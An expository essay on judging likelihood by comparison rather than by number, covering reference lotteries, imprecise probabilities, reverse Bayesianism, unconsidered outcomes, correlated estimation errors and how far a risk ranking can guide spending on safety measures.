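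Because the lists can have any length, *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes the condition as an infinite list of axioms. For a given number of outcomes, a finite check is enough. Conder and Slinko's *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture* cites a proof that lists of up to four events suffice for five outcomes. Collecting the judgements is the larger obstacle. Five outcomes form 32 events and 496 pairs of events, and ten outcomes form more than half a million pairs. No panel of experts will answer that many questions, so in practice a ranking covers only a small part of the comparisons the theory assumes.

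### From many probabilities to one

The rocket ranking meets Scott's condition and still fits many probability assignments. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that only one assignment fits if, whenever Y is more likely than X, one can divide everything that could happen into finitely many parts, each so improbable that adding any one of them to X still leaves X less likely than Y. Coin tosses can supply such parts, since any particular sequence of 20 tosses has a chance of about one in a million. Longer sequences give smaller parts, so one can measure an event's probability more and more closely by counting how many sequences together are about as likely as the event.

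Savage derived the ranking from choices. A person considers X more likely than Y if they would rather win a prize if X happens than win the same prize if Y happens. In *Cognitive Foundations of Probability*, Gilboa and Schmeidler credit Savage, de Finetti and Frank Ramsey with showing that preferences that are observable in principle can determine a unique probability. Savage's derivation requires infinitely many possibilities, because it must be possible to divide them into parts with arbitrarily small probabilities. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* instead uses a finite set of options and starts from one chance event that the person treats as having a probability of one half.

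The practical version of Savage's assumption is a reference lottery, a chance device with known odds. Suppose one of the engineers imagines drawing from 1,000 numbered tickets and judges whether a pad explosion is more likely than drawing a ticket numbered 500 or below. If not, the engineer compares the explosion with drawing one numbered 250 or below, and so on. If the engineer ends up judging the explosion more likely than drawing one of 10 tickets but less likely than drawing one of 20, the engineer's probability of an explosion is between 1 and 2 per cent, even though the engineer never stated a probability. Each comparison at the midpoint halves the remaining range, so ten comparisons narrow it to about a thousandth and 20 to about a millionth, given enough tickets.

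Yudkowsky made this kind of comparison between the Large Hadron Collider and a doomsday lottery. Unlike Karnofsky's $100 tickets, the method involves no prize, so it works even for human extinction.

### Pairs that nobody can compare

Someone may rank outcomes by likelihood but refuse to give numerical probabilities. If they can compare the likelihood of an outcome with that of drawing a ticket from any given set in the reference lottery, their answers already determine the outcome's probability as precisely as anyone could want. Their refusal makes sense only if some of these comparisons have no answer.

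The economist John Maynard Keynes held in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that numbers make sense for probabilities only in a very special type of case. He thought that some probabilities cannot be compared at all, and that others can be ranked although nobody can measure the difference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the passage.

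The mathematician Bernard Koopman allowed for such gaps in *The Bases of Probability* (1940) by dropping the axiom that any two events can be compared. He assumed that, for each number n, one can imagine a lottery with n equally likely tickets, exactly one of which wins. Let t be the largest number of tickets judged no more likely to include the winner than the outcome is to occur, and T the smallest number judged no less likely. As n grows, t/n approaches the outcome's lower probability and T/n its upper probability. The outcome has a numerical probability only if the two are equal. Suppose the engineer judges the outcome at least as likely as a win with 10 tickets in 1,000 and no more likely than a win with 20, but can't compare it with any share in between, however many tickets the lottery has. The lower probability is then 1 per cent and the upper 2 per cent.

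If the engineer cannot say whether the explosion is more likely than 15, 16 or 17 tickets, the engineer is not judging the explosion and 15 tickets equally likely. If those two were tied, adding a ticket would break the tie, and the engineer would have to judge 16 tickets more likely than the explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the same test for two goods when a person can neither prefer one nor treat them as equal.

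The gap can have two causes. The statistician I. J. Good, on the usual reading, imagined an exact probability hidden in a "black box" to which people have only indirect access. If so, more patient questioning should narrow the gap. The philosopher Isaac Levi replied that a person may have examined their beliefs carefully and concluded that the evidence does not justify any exact figure. In that case, more questions would produce arbitrary answers, and only more evidence would narrow the gap.

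### A set of probabilities in place of one

An incomplete ranking corresponds to a set of probability assignments. According to *Intuitions about Ordered Beliefs Leading to Probabilistic Models* (2013), the set contains every assignment that fits at least one way of completing the ranking without changing the judgements already made. Philosophers and statisticians call such a set an imprecise probability.

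One can also derive the ranking from the set. Under the rule in *The Logic of Cardinality Comparison Without the Axiom of Choice* (2022), one event is more likely than another if it is more likely under every assignment in the set. If the rocket engineers judge only that a ≻ b ≻ c, the set contains 49, 48 and 3 per cent, but also 90, 9 and 1 per cent. Success is less likely than failure under the first assignment and more likely under the second, so that comparison stays open. Every assignment makes {a, c} more likely than {b, c}, so the engineers should accept that judgement even if they have never thought about it. Konek reports that Rios Insua in 1992 and Alon and Lehrer in 2014 found the exact condition, a stronger form of Scott's, under which an incomplete ranking matches a set in this way. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) studies which axioms guarantee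 the weaker property that a partial ordering fits at least one probability assignment.

A set of probability assignments contains more information than a range for each outcome. For example, suppose a new kind of reactor loses cooling if its pump fails, and an otherwise identical reactor has a backup pump. Engineers put the chance of the main pump failing at 1 to 10 per cent a year, and think the backup would then fail 10 to 50 per cent of the time. The chance of losing cooling each year is therefore 1 to 10 per cent without the backup and 0.1 to 5 per cent with it. Both reactors share the uncertainty about the main pump, so under every assignment in the set, the reactor without a backup is two to ten times as likely to lose cooling. The ranges alone don't show this, because they overlap.

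Imprecision can also arise when every component has an exact probability. If two safety systems each fail 1 per cent of the time and nothing more is known, the chance that both fail together could be anywhere from zero to 1 per cent. An analyst who assumes that the failures are independent gets an exact figure of 0.01 per cent, but the systems' separate failure records cannot support that assumption.

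### The dispute over precision

Defenders of imprecise probabilities argue that beliefs should be no more exact than the evidence. Someone who has watched a fair coin land thousands of times and someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias might both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, although only the first has evidence for it. Sets of probabilities can show the difference, because the first person's set contains only 50 per cent and the second person's contains everything from 0 to 100 per cent. The philosopher James Joyce wrote in 2010 that adopting an exact probability on thin evidence often amounts to "pretending that you have lots and lots of information that you simply don't have".

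*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even when the evidence seems too thin to support one, because nobody can explain how an inexact probability should guide choices. Elga grants that the opposing view is appealing. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No statistics, symmetries or theories help us work out the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and any exact answer seems silly. He also mentions Keynes's example of the obsolescence of a new invention.

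His argument uses two bets on some claim H, which the same person offers one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain, so rejecting both is a mistake. People who have an exact probability for H and maximise their expected winnings never reject both. They accept A if their probability is below 60 per cent and B if it is above 40 per cent, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

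If someone's probability for H ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, the expected value of A falls across that range from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, while that of B rises from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If this person may reject any bet whose expected value is positive at some probabilities in the range and negative at others, they may reject A and then B, and so forgo a certain gain of $5. Betting as though their probability were the midpoint, 45 per cent, would avoid this, but they would then have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as the exact probability they wanted to avoid.

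Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objected that Elga had not ruled out every rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities, and Sahlin and Weirich pointed to one that his argument does not rule out. It tells people to choose the option whose lowest expected value, over all the probabilities in their set, is highest. Someone who has no idea about H and follows this rule can look ahead. After accepting A, they would also accept B, since that turns a possible $10 loss into a certain $5 gain. After rejecting A, they would reject B as well and end up with nothing. So they accept A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the rule escapes his argument, but noted that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that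 Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong.

Elga's argument therefore shows at most that someone with imprecise probabilities has to consider related choices together, which careful planners do anyway. It does not show that beliefs must be exact. It also does not affect Joyce's point, since a rule that produces consistent bets does not supply the missing evidence.

Imprecise probabilities have other drawbacks that matter more for unprecedented outcomes. Suppose a new technology is either dangerous, with a 10 per cent chance of an accident each year, or perfectly safe. Thirty years pass without an accident. If the technology is dangerous, the chance of this was about 4 per cent. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that it is dangerous should now be about 4 per cent confident. But someone who began with the full range from 0 to 100 per cent still has the full range,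 because any final probability can be reached from a starting probability close enough to 100 per cent, however strong the evidence. Philosophers call this failure of the range to narrow belief inertia.

The statistician Peter Walley accepted that total ignorance has this consequence and recommended starting with slightly less than total ignorance. An initial range from 1 to 99 per cent does change, to between 0.04 and 81 per cent after the thirty years. But the upper end depends heavily on the initial maximum, and would be 98 per cent if that maximum were 99.9 per cent. Someone who finds a single exact probability arbitrary therefore has to choose two exact numbers, one for each end of the initial range.

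New information can even widen a range. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on the heads side of a fair coin if it is true, or on the tails side if it is false. They write its denial on the other side and hide which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads was 50 per cent and is now as vague as your probability for the claim. The same would have happened if the denial had come up. Defenders of ranges reply that each probability in the set has responded correctly to the evidence, but it is still odd that you can know before the toss that looking at the coin will leave you less certain.

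Ranges are also harder to score than single probabilities. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they believe. The Brier and logarithmic rules are strictly proper for single probabilities, but a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane shows that no rule is strictly proper for imprecise ones. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use this theorem to argue that Joyce cannot consistently hold both that imprecise probabilities can be rational and that a belief is rational because of its accuracy. The theorem also means that a forecasting contest cannot use a score that always rewards participants for reporting their honest range.

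The dispute continues among people who set priorities for charity. Some argue that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action over another, because the probabilities of the distant consequences are too imprecise. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sides with Elga and dismisses that argument on that basis.

### Are comparisons more basic than numbers?

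Some philosophers hold that numerical degrees of belief are only a way of describing comparisons. Elliott defines this view, comparativism, as the claim that comparative confidence is strictly more fundamental than absolute confidence. The view has some intuitive appeal. In an example from Titelbaum, a person is more confident that fission is a viable energy source than that fusion is, and they can be sure of this without having a number in mind for either.

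In the three-outcome rocket example, one engineer's probabilities are 35, 33 and 32 per cent, and another's are 49, 48 and 3 per cent. They rank all eight events identically, so if their beliefs consist only of comparisons among those events, they believe the same thing. Yet one thinks a pad explosion is about ten times as likely as the other does. A comparativist can answer that the engineers would disagree if asked to compare the explosion with tickets in a lottery. This answer is a good one for people who can make those comparisons, but it means that an ordinary ranked list of risks contains far fewer judgements than the theory needs.

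Ratio judgements raise a similar question. A comparativist can say that rolling a five or a six is twice as likely as rolling a six because the first event splits into two that are each as likely as a six. A core melt does not split this way, so a comparativist has to relate it to tickets instead. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* notes that not everyone accepts that such ratios mean anything. Joyce argued in 2015 that the probabilities in standard decision theory work like temperatures in Celsius, where one can compare the sizes of two differences but cannot call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10. If he is right, "ten times as likely" describes the scale theorists use, not the strength of anyone's belief.

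Gilboa and Schmeidler consider a person who judges a new case from past cases that are only partly relevant to it. They show how to work out the weight this person gives each past case from how the person ranks outcomes by likelihood. An assessor who cannot defend a single reference class might use such a method to make their weighting explicit, but it would not show that the weighting is right.

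A theory built on comparisons also needs a rule for revising them when people learn something. *Comparative Learning* (Eva 2023) examines one called comparative conditionalisation. Roughly, after learning E, a person ranks X above Y if they previously considered X and E together more likely than Y and E together. Suppose someone considers the new technology more likely to be dangerous than safe, and then sees thirty years without an accident. To apply the rule, they have to know whether they had considered a dangerous technology with no accidents in thirty years more likely than a safe one with the same record. The record reverses their ranking if the initial odds of danger were below about 24 to one, but they cannot tell from the original ranking alone whether they were.

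## Unconsidered outcomes and shared errors

The rocket engineers assumed that their rocket would reach orbit, break up in flight or explode on the pad. If its engines could also fail to start, the probabilities of those three outcomes must add up to less than 100 per cent, so at least one of the engineers' figures is too high. But they may still be right about how many times more likely the rocket is to reach orbit than to explode on the pad.

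Assessors who divide 100 per cent among listed outcomes have to decide how much to set aside for the catch-all, the possibility that something not on the list will happen. Estimating the ratio between the probabilities of two listed outcomes does not require that decision. A ratio can also be accurate when both probabilities are wrong, if they are wrong by about the same factor. These are the main theoretical reasons for trusting a comparison more than a numerical probability, but neither applies to every pair of outcomes.

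### Salmon's ratios

Philosophers of science encountered the problem of the catch-all when they applied Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to scientific theories. To calculate how probable a theory is after an experiment, they needed to know how probable the result was overall, which depends partly on how probable it would be if none of the known theories were true. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), called this last probability "totally intractable". The theories nobody has thought of may include future discoveries that explain the result perfectly, so estimating this probability would mean guessing the future history of science.

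Salmon proposed comparing theories two at a time. If T₁ and T₂ are theories and E is the evidence, then

P(T₁|E) / P(T₂|E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E|T₁) / P(E|T₂)].

The overall probability of the evidence is the same for both theories, so it cancels when they are compared. One of his examples, slightly adapted, is a coin that lands heads 63 times in 100 tosses. Someone initially thought the coin ten times as likely to be fair as to have a 60 per cent chance of heads. The result is about 25 times as probable with the biased coin, so the coin is now about 2.5 times as likely to have that bias as to be fair. The calculation doesn't require a probability for any other way the coin or the tossing might be faulty.

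However, the method never shows whether either theory is probable. Salmon acknowledged this, and he cited Abner Shimony's advice to give the catch-all a fairly high probability from the start, because scientists have so often chosen between theories before anyone had conceived the right one. In 1831, for example, the physicist David Brewster admitted that the wave theory of light explained and predicted more than any rival, but he still thought it false. Among other things, it could not explain the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases, and neither could the particle theory. The lines turned out to depend on the structure of atoms, which classical physics could not account for. Brewster's contemporaries had good reasons to rank waves above particles, but neither theory was adequate.

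Ho and colleagues could convert climate experts' ratios into probabilities because the six intervals covered every possible amount of emissions. A list of technological accidents can be complete in this way only if it includes a category for "anything else".

### Reverse Bayesianism

When someone thinks of an outcome that was missing from their list, its probability has to come from the outcomes already there. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reducing all of those outcomes' probabilities by the same proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same.

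Imagine engineers who think that if a new type of battery fails, the cause will be overheating, a leak or a crack. They then realise that gas might build up inside the battery, and give this a probability of 0.2. Each of the old causes loses a fifth of its probability.

| Cause of failure | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A: overheating | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| B: leak | 0.3 | 0.24 |
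| C: crack | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| D: gas | not considered | 0.2 |

Overheating is still twice as likely as a leak and six times as likely as a crack. The rule is called "reverse" because it does the opposite of ordinary Bayesian learning, which rules out possibilities and scales up the rest. If tests later showed that gas could not build up, the engineers would divide its 0.2 among the other causes in proportion to their probabilities and return to their original figures.

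Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the assumption that discovering a new outcome should not change which of two options a person prefers if both options have the same result when that outcome occurs. Before the engineers thought of gas, they valued a ticket paying $100 if a failure came from overheating the same as one paying $200 if it came from a leak, since each had an expected value of $60. Neither ticket pays anything if the cause is gas, so the engineers should still value the two equally, at $48 each. They can do so only if they still consider overheating twice as likely as a leak.

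The theory covers several sorts of discovery. Columbus discovered a new consequence of sailing west, a continent he could not have included in his plans. Fermi's first nuclear chain reaction in 1942 gave people a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which were already familiar. In Panama, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls spread yellow fever. The discovery in that case was a link between a familiar action and a familiar disease.

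In the formal model, a state specifies the consequence of every available action. Two actions with two possible consequences make four states. Adding a third consequence creates five new states, and the probabilities of the original four keep the same ratios to each other. Adding a third action instead splits each of the original four states into two, and the total probabilities of the four pairs keep the same ratios. *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) also allows for discoveries that rule out states people had thought possible.

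Karni and Vierø admit that their theory does not predict how probable the new outcome is, but reply that Bayesian theory does not explain where people's initial probabilities come from either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help the battery engineers. If they can afford either a cooling system that prevents all overheating failures or a casing that prevents half of all failures whatever the cause, cooling is better under the original list, preventing 60 per cent of failures rather than 50. Once gas is added to the list, the casing is slightly better, by 50 per cent to 48, even though overheating is still twice as probable as leaks.

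The engineers might allow for unknown causes in advance. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who have beliefs about how likely they are to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that it is clear what such beliefs are about. To define a catch-all such as "everything else", a person would seem to need to grasp all the possibilities, including those they cannot describe. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and argues that orthodox Bayesian theory can use them to handle growing awareness.

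Even if the idea is coherent, the number needs a basis. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin that bases it on a person's past experience of overlooking things. If a fifth of the failures in a battery company's earlier products had causes that nobody had foreseen, for example, the company could use that fraction. A company with no earlier products would have to take the fraction from another technology, which brings back the reference class problem.

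### Discoveries that change the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson accept that when you discover a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of those you had already considered often stay the same, but they deny that rationality always requires this. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although you had considered both possibilities from the start.

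A discovery can have this effect even if it only divides up the old possibilities. Suppose you are wondering whether the foreign-language film at your local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and you realise that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and will have chosen something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You therefore become more confident than before that the film is a thriller rather than a comedy.

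A defender of the rule could say that the change happens in two steps. First the list of outcomes grows while the ratios between their probabilities stay the same, and then the person learns something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps that could count as learning, so the only reason to separate them is to save the rule. They conclude that the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities should stay the same when the discovery is not evidence for one outcome over the other.

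The philosopher Anna Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, doubts that any formal restriction of this sort can work. She compares two cases with the same structure:

| | The singer in the shower | The coin |
|---|---|---|
| Initial beliefs | The singer is the landlord (50 per cent) or Bob, the only tenant you know of (50 per cent) | The coin lands heads (50 per cent) or tails, which you think always shows a lion (50 per cent) |
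| Discovery | There might be another tenant | Some coins show Stonehenge on the tails side |
| Ratio that should stay the same | Landlord to Bob | Heads to tails |
| Ratio that should change | Landlord to tenant | Heads to lion |

In the shower case, the new tenant's probability comes from both the landlord's and Bob's, so the singer is more likely than before to be a tenant. Treating the coin case the same way could give heads 40 per cent, the lion 40 and Stonehenge 20, which is absurd for a fair coin. Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's. Steele and Stefánsson's condition, as Mahtani formalises it, permits the 40-40-20 split because heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge.

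Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to the flat would be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, but a close friend who often stayed there would be astonished. These dispositions help determine how the ratios should change, but a list of stated probabilities leaves them out. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies by separating two steps: revising the list of possibilities and extending beliefs to the new list. He takes Mahtani's cases to show that philosophers need a theory of how the list is revised before they can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism.

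Both of Mahtani's cases have counterparts in engineering. If two types of airliner have long records, their crash rates are known, like the chance of heads. Finding a new cause of crashes changes how investigators divide each rate among causes without changing the rate itself. For a reactor accident that has never happened, analysts such as Rasmussen's team have to estimate the total probability by adding up the probabilities of the routes they can think of, so each new route increases the total.

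Suppose the known routes to a core melt have a total probability of 40 in a million per year at one plant and 20 in a million at another. An analyst then discovers that a fire could disable the safety systems, which adds 30 in a million at each plant. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. If only the second plant is vulnerable to such a fire, the totals become 40 and 50 in a million, and the ranking reverses. Salmon's cancellation does not prevent this, because he compared fully specified theories, whereas "a core melt at the first plant" includes melts by routes that nobody has listed. The catch-all therefore leaves the ratio between two unprecedented accidents roughly unchanged only if the overlooked routes add little to either probability or raise both by about the same factor.

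Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, gives a case in which the ratios between probabilities change because they rested on little evidence. You know nothing about Jan's politics, so you give a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. Then you learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might now reasonably give a quarter to each of the four positions, as you would have if you had known about them from the start. That makes Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative. The equal weighting of the IPCC's emissions scenarios had the same weakness.

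According to Pettigrew, a discovery can make people stop relying on their earlier probabilities. Suppose you consider three political positions Jan might hold and give each a probability of a third. You would then pay £1 for each of three bets, one per position, that return £3 if Jan holds that position. You break even if your list is complete, but you lose £3 if Jan is a leftist and your list left that out. Realising this gives you a reason to reconsider your probabilities for Jan's politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left in the wild. Pettigrew thinks that most discoveries have only local effects like this, so comparisons between outcomes not closely related to the discovery usually still hold.

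### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a related objection to inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available explanation best accounts for the evidence. As Dellsén explains in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, the explanations people have thought of may all be false, in which case choosing the best of them leads to a false belief. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen, add that this holds even if the best of all possible explanations is generally true. People can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, so they need a further reason to think that one of them is true.

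Peter Lipton replied that one can always compare an explanation with its denial. One of the two must be true, so there is no catch-all. Dellsén answers with an example from Jonathan Weisberg. You come home to find the lock broken and your valuables missing, and you suspect a burglary. The statement that there was no burglary explains none of this, so burglary is easily the better explanation, but any other story that explained the mess would also be better than its own denial. Likelihood judgements have a similar difficulty. Deciding whether an outcome is more likely than its denial means deciding whether its probability is above 50 per cent, which is a judgement about its absolute level.

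Other replies restrict the inference or the objection. Jonah Schupbach argued that a rule of inference is not at fault if someone applies it to a poor list. That may be right, but the person still gets a poor answer. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference*, would allow the inference only to people who have certain justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which means waiting until an inquiry is fairly advanced. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that comparing an explanation with its rivals is what justifies it. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, points out that the objection assumes the truth is always more likely to lie outside the set of explanations considered than inside it.

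That assumption is much too strong for house fires, whose causes investigators have catalogued for generations. It is more plausible for the first failure of a new technology. If the battery engineers should have set aside 90 per cent for unknown causes, the probability of overheating would be only 6 per cent, though it would still be the most likely cause on their list.

### Errors that cancel

Engineers who overlook the build-up of gas overstate the probability of each other cause by 25 per cent, so the error cancels out in the ratios between those probabilities. Most errors, however, are only partly shared between estimates. The following illustrative calculation, which is not from a published study, shows how much of their error two estimates must share for a comparison between them to be reliable.

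It is convenient to measure errors in orders of magnitude. An error of +1 means that an estimate is ten times too high, and an error of −1 that it is ten times too low. Let e_A and e_B be the errors in the estimates for outcomes A and B, with standard deviations sA and sB, and let r be the correlation between them. The logarithm of the ratio is the logarithm of A's probability minus that of B's, so the error in it is e_A − e_B. The variance of this difference is

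sA² + sB² − 2r·sA·sB.

If both estimates have the same standard deviation s, the variance is 2s²(1 − r). This is smaller than s², the variance of either estimate, only if r is greater than one half. If r is less than one half, the ratio is known less precisely than either probability, because it contains the errors of both. If each error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, r is the shared part's fraction of the variance, so the ratio is known more precisely than either probability only if the shared part has the larger variance.

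A ranking can be correct even if the estimated ratio is inaccurate, since it only has to put the right outcome first. If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, the chance of a correct ranking is Φ(g / (s√(2(1 − r)))), where g is the true gap in orders of magnitude and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes that each estimate's error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (s = 1).

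| Correlation r | Typical error in the ratio | Chance of the right order if A is 10 times as likely | Chance if A is twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A factor of 26 | 76 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 0.5 | A factor of 10 | 84 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 0.9 | A factor of 2.8 | 99 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 0.99 | A factor of 1.4 | More than 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent |

If the errors in two probability estimates have a correlation of 0.9, assessors will almost always recognise which outcome is more probable when the probabilities differ tenfold, but they will choose the wrong one one time in four when the difference is twofold. Their estimate of either probability will still be off by more than a factor of ten about a third of the time.

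Shared errors help much less if one outcome's probability is far better known than the other's. The ratio of the two probabilities can be more certain than both individual estimates only if r, the correlation between their errors, exceeds the larger standard deviation divided by twice the smaller. This is impossible when the larger is more than twice the smaller. If the error is one order of magnitude for a reactor accident and a tenth of an order for a hurricane, the error in their ratio is at least 0.9 orders, even with perfect correlation. Comparing the accident with a hurricane may make its likelihood easier to picture, but the comparison is about as uncertain as the estimate of the accident's probability.

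If two probabilities are far enough apart, analysts can usually rank them correctly even when their estimates are poor. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that an earthquake killing 1,000 people was 20,000 times more likely than a reactor accident killing as many. If that is the true ratio, analysts whose reactor estimates are typically off by a factor of 100 would still judge the earthquake more likely about 98 per cent of the time.

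### Which outcomes share errors

Estimates for two versions of one design probably share the most errors. For the reactors with and without a backup pump, any error about the main pump cancels out of the ratio. Estimates for two sizes of the same accident also share errors. The ratio between the chances of a melt that kills 100 people and one that kills 1,000 depends on what happens after the melt, such as whether the containment holds and which way the wind blows.

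The same reasoning applies to a single outcome with and without a precaution. Analysts who cannot say how likely a laboratory leak is may still be able to say that a second airlock would halve the risk, if they have good evidence about airlocks. They could not say how many leaks it would prevent. If the airlock's effect is the main unknown, their estimate of the relative risk is no more reliable than their estimates of the absolute risks.

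Estimates for outcomes from different fields share far fewer sources of error. In Rasmussen's study, a wrong failure rate for valves would not have affected the estimate for meteors. Estimates of human extinction from AI and from an engineered virus share some error, because both depend on how well scattered survivors could recover from a global collapse. But more of the error probably comes from whether people can control an advanced AI system and whether a virus can reach everyone, which are separate questions.

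Some errors move two probabilities in opposite directions. If an engineer knows a battery's overall failure rate but attributes too many failures to overheating, they must attribute too few to other causes. With a correlation of −0.5 between the errors, the error in the ratio grows to a factor of 54, and the chance of recognising a tenfold difference falls to 72 per cent. Rival explanations of the same event are therefore harder to compare than they would be if the errors were uncorrelated.

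An assessor who overstates every small probability tenfold will still get the ratios between them right, but this benefit disappears if one person estimates A and another estimates B. It also disappears if the assessor avoids going below 1 per cent, as with Karnofsky's "modesty probabilities". Outcomes with true probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a million would both receive 1 per cent, and the thousandfold difference between them would be lost.

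For unprecedented outcomes, nobody can measure r from a record of past errors. Analysts can run a model thousands of times with different values for its uncertain inputs and see how closely the two probabilities move together. This method captures only the errors that the model includes, and several models that agree on an order may all omit the same thing. Overlooking a route that adds the same amount to both probabilities, like the fire that threatened both plants, leaves the order correct but makes the estimated ratio too large.

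Shared errors also make totals less reliable. When a regulator adds up the risks of 50 reactors, independent errors partly offset each other, since some estimates are too high and others too low. If all 50 estimates rely on the same mistaken failure rate, that mistake shifts them all in the same direction and doesn't cancel out. The regulator can then be confident about which plant is the most dangerous but have very little idea how many accidents to expect.

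## Which decisions a ranking can settle

That regulator can decide which plant to inspect first, but not how many inspectors to hire. The first decision depends on how the probabilities compare with each other, and the second on how large they are.

### Which first, and whether at all

Suppose a hazard has probability p in the coming year and would cause a loss L. A measure against it costs c a year and reduces its probability by a proportion r, so r is 0.5 if the measure halves the probability. The measure prevents an expected loss of p·L·r a year, or p·L·r/c for every dollar spent. A measure against hazard A therefore prevents more loss per dollar than one against hazard B if

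(p_A / p_B) × (L_A / L_B) × (r_A / r_B) × (c_B / c_A) > 1.

The probabilities appear only as a ratio, so a ratio judgement is enough to put the two measures in order. But a measure is worth its cost only if p·L·r is greater than c, which means

p > c / (L·r).

This condition contains the probability of a single hazard, so a ratio judgement alone cannot settle it.

Imagine a company that plans to run driverless electric ferries and worries about collisions in harbour and battery fires at sea.

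| | Collision | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (L) | $20 million | $100 million |
| Measure | Extra radar | Battery insulation |
| Cost a year (c) | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Reduction in probability (r) | 50 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Loss prevented per dollar | 50 × p | 200 × p |
| Worth buying if p is above | 2 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

If engineers judge a collision three times as likely as a fire, insulation still prevents more loss per dollar than radar. Radar would rank first only if collisions were more than four times as likely, so even a rough ratio is enough to rank the two measures. But the same ratio of three could hold whether the annual probability of fire is 0.1, 0.6 or 1 per cent. The company should buy neither measure in the first case, only insulation in the second, and both in the third.

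Ranking the measures by loss prevented per dollar is correct only if the company can spend any leftover money equally well. If it has exactly $200,000, it can afford either measure but not both. The engineers' ratio is again enough to show that radar is the better purchase, because radar would prevent one and a half times as much loss as insulation, although less per dollar.

### What a bare ranking adds

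A ranking of two hazards by likelihood, without a ratio, is enough to decide which to address first if the likelier hazard would cause at least as great a loss and the measure against it works at least as well and costs no more. In the ferry example, a collision is likelier but a fire would do more damage, so the ranking alone doesn't settle which to address first.

A ranking of outcomes by likelihood also limits the expected loss. Fishburn's *Analysis of Decisions with Incomplete Knowledge of Probabilities* examined how far inequalities and bounds on probabilities can order strategies, and Kmietowicz and Pearman studied how to find each strategy's highest and lowest expected values when only the ranking of outcomes is known. If L₁ to Lₙ are the losses from the most to the least likely outcome, the expected loss must lie between the smallest and largest of the averages L₁, (L₁ + L₂)/2, and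 so on up to (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n.

| Outcome, most likely first | Loss | Partial average |
|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0 | 0 |
| Local accident | 10 | 5 |
| Global catastrophe | 1,000 | 337 |

With this ranking, the expected loss could be anything from 0, if an accident is certain not to happen, to about 337, if the three outcomes are equally likely.

The rule works because any set of probabilities ranked from most to least likely is a mixture of simple cases, in which the first k outcomes are equally likely and the rest are impossible. The weight on case k is k(pₖ − pₖ₊₁), taking the probability after the last one as zero. The weights add up to one, and the ranking ensures that none is negative. For probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the average loss in its case gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 337, or about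 102. Multiplying each outcome's loss by its probability and adding the results gives the same figure.

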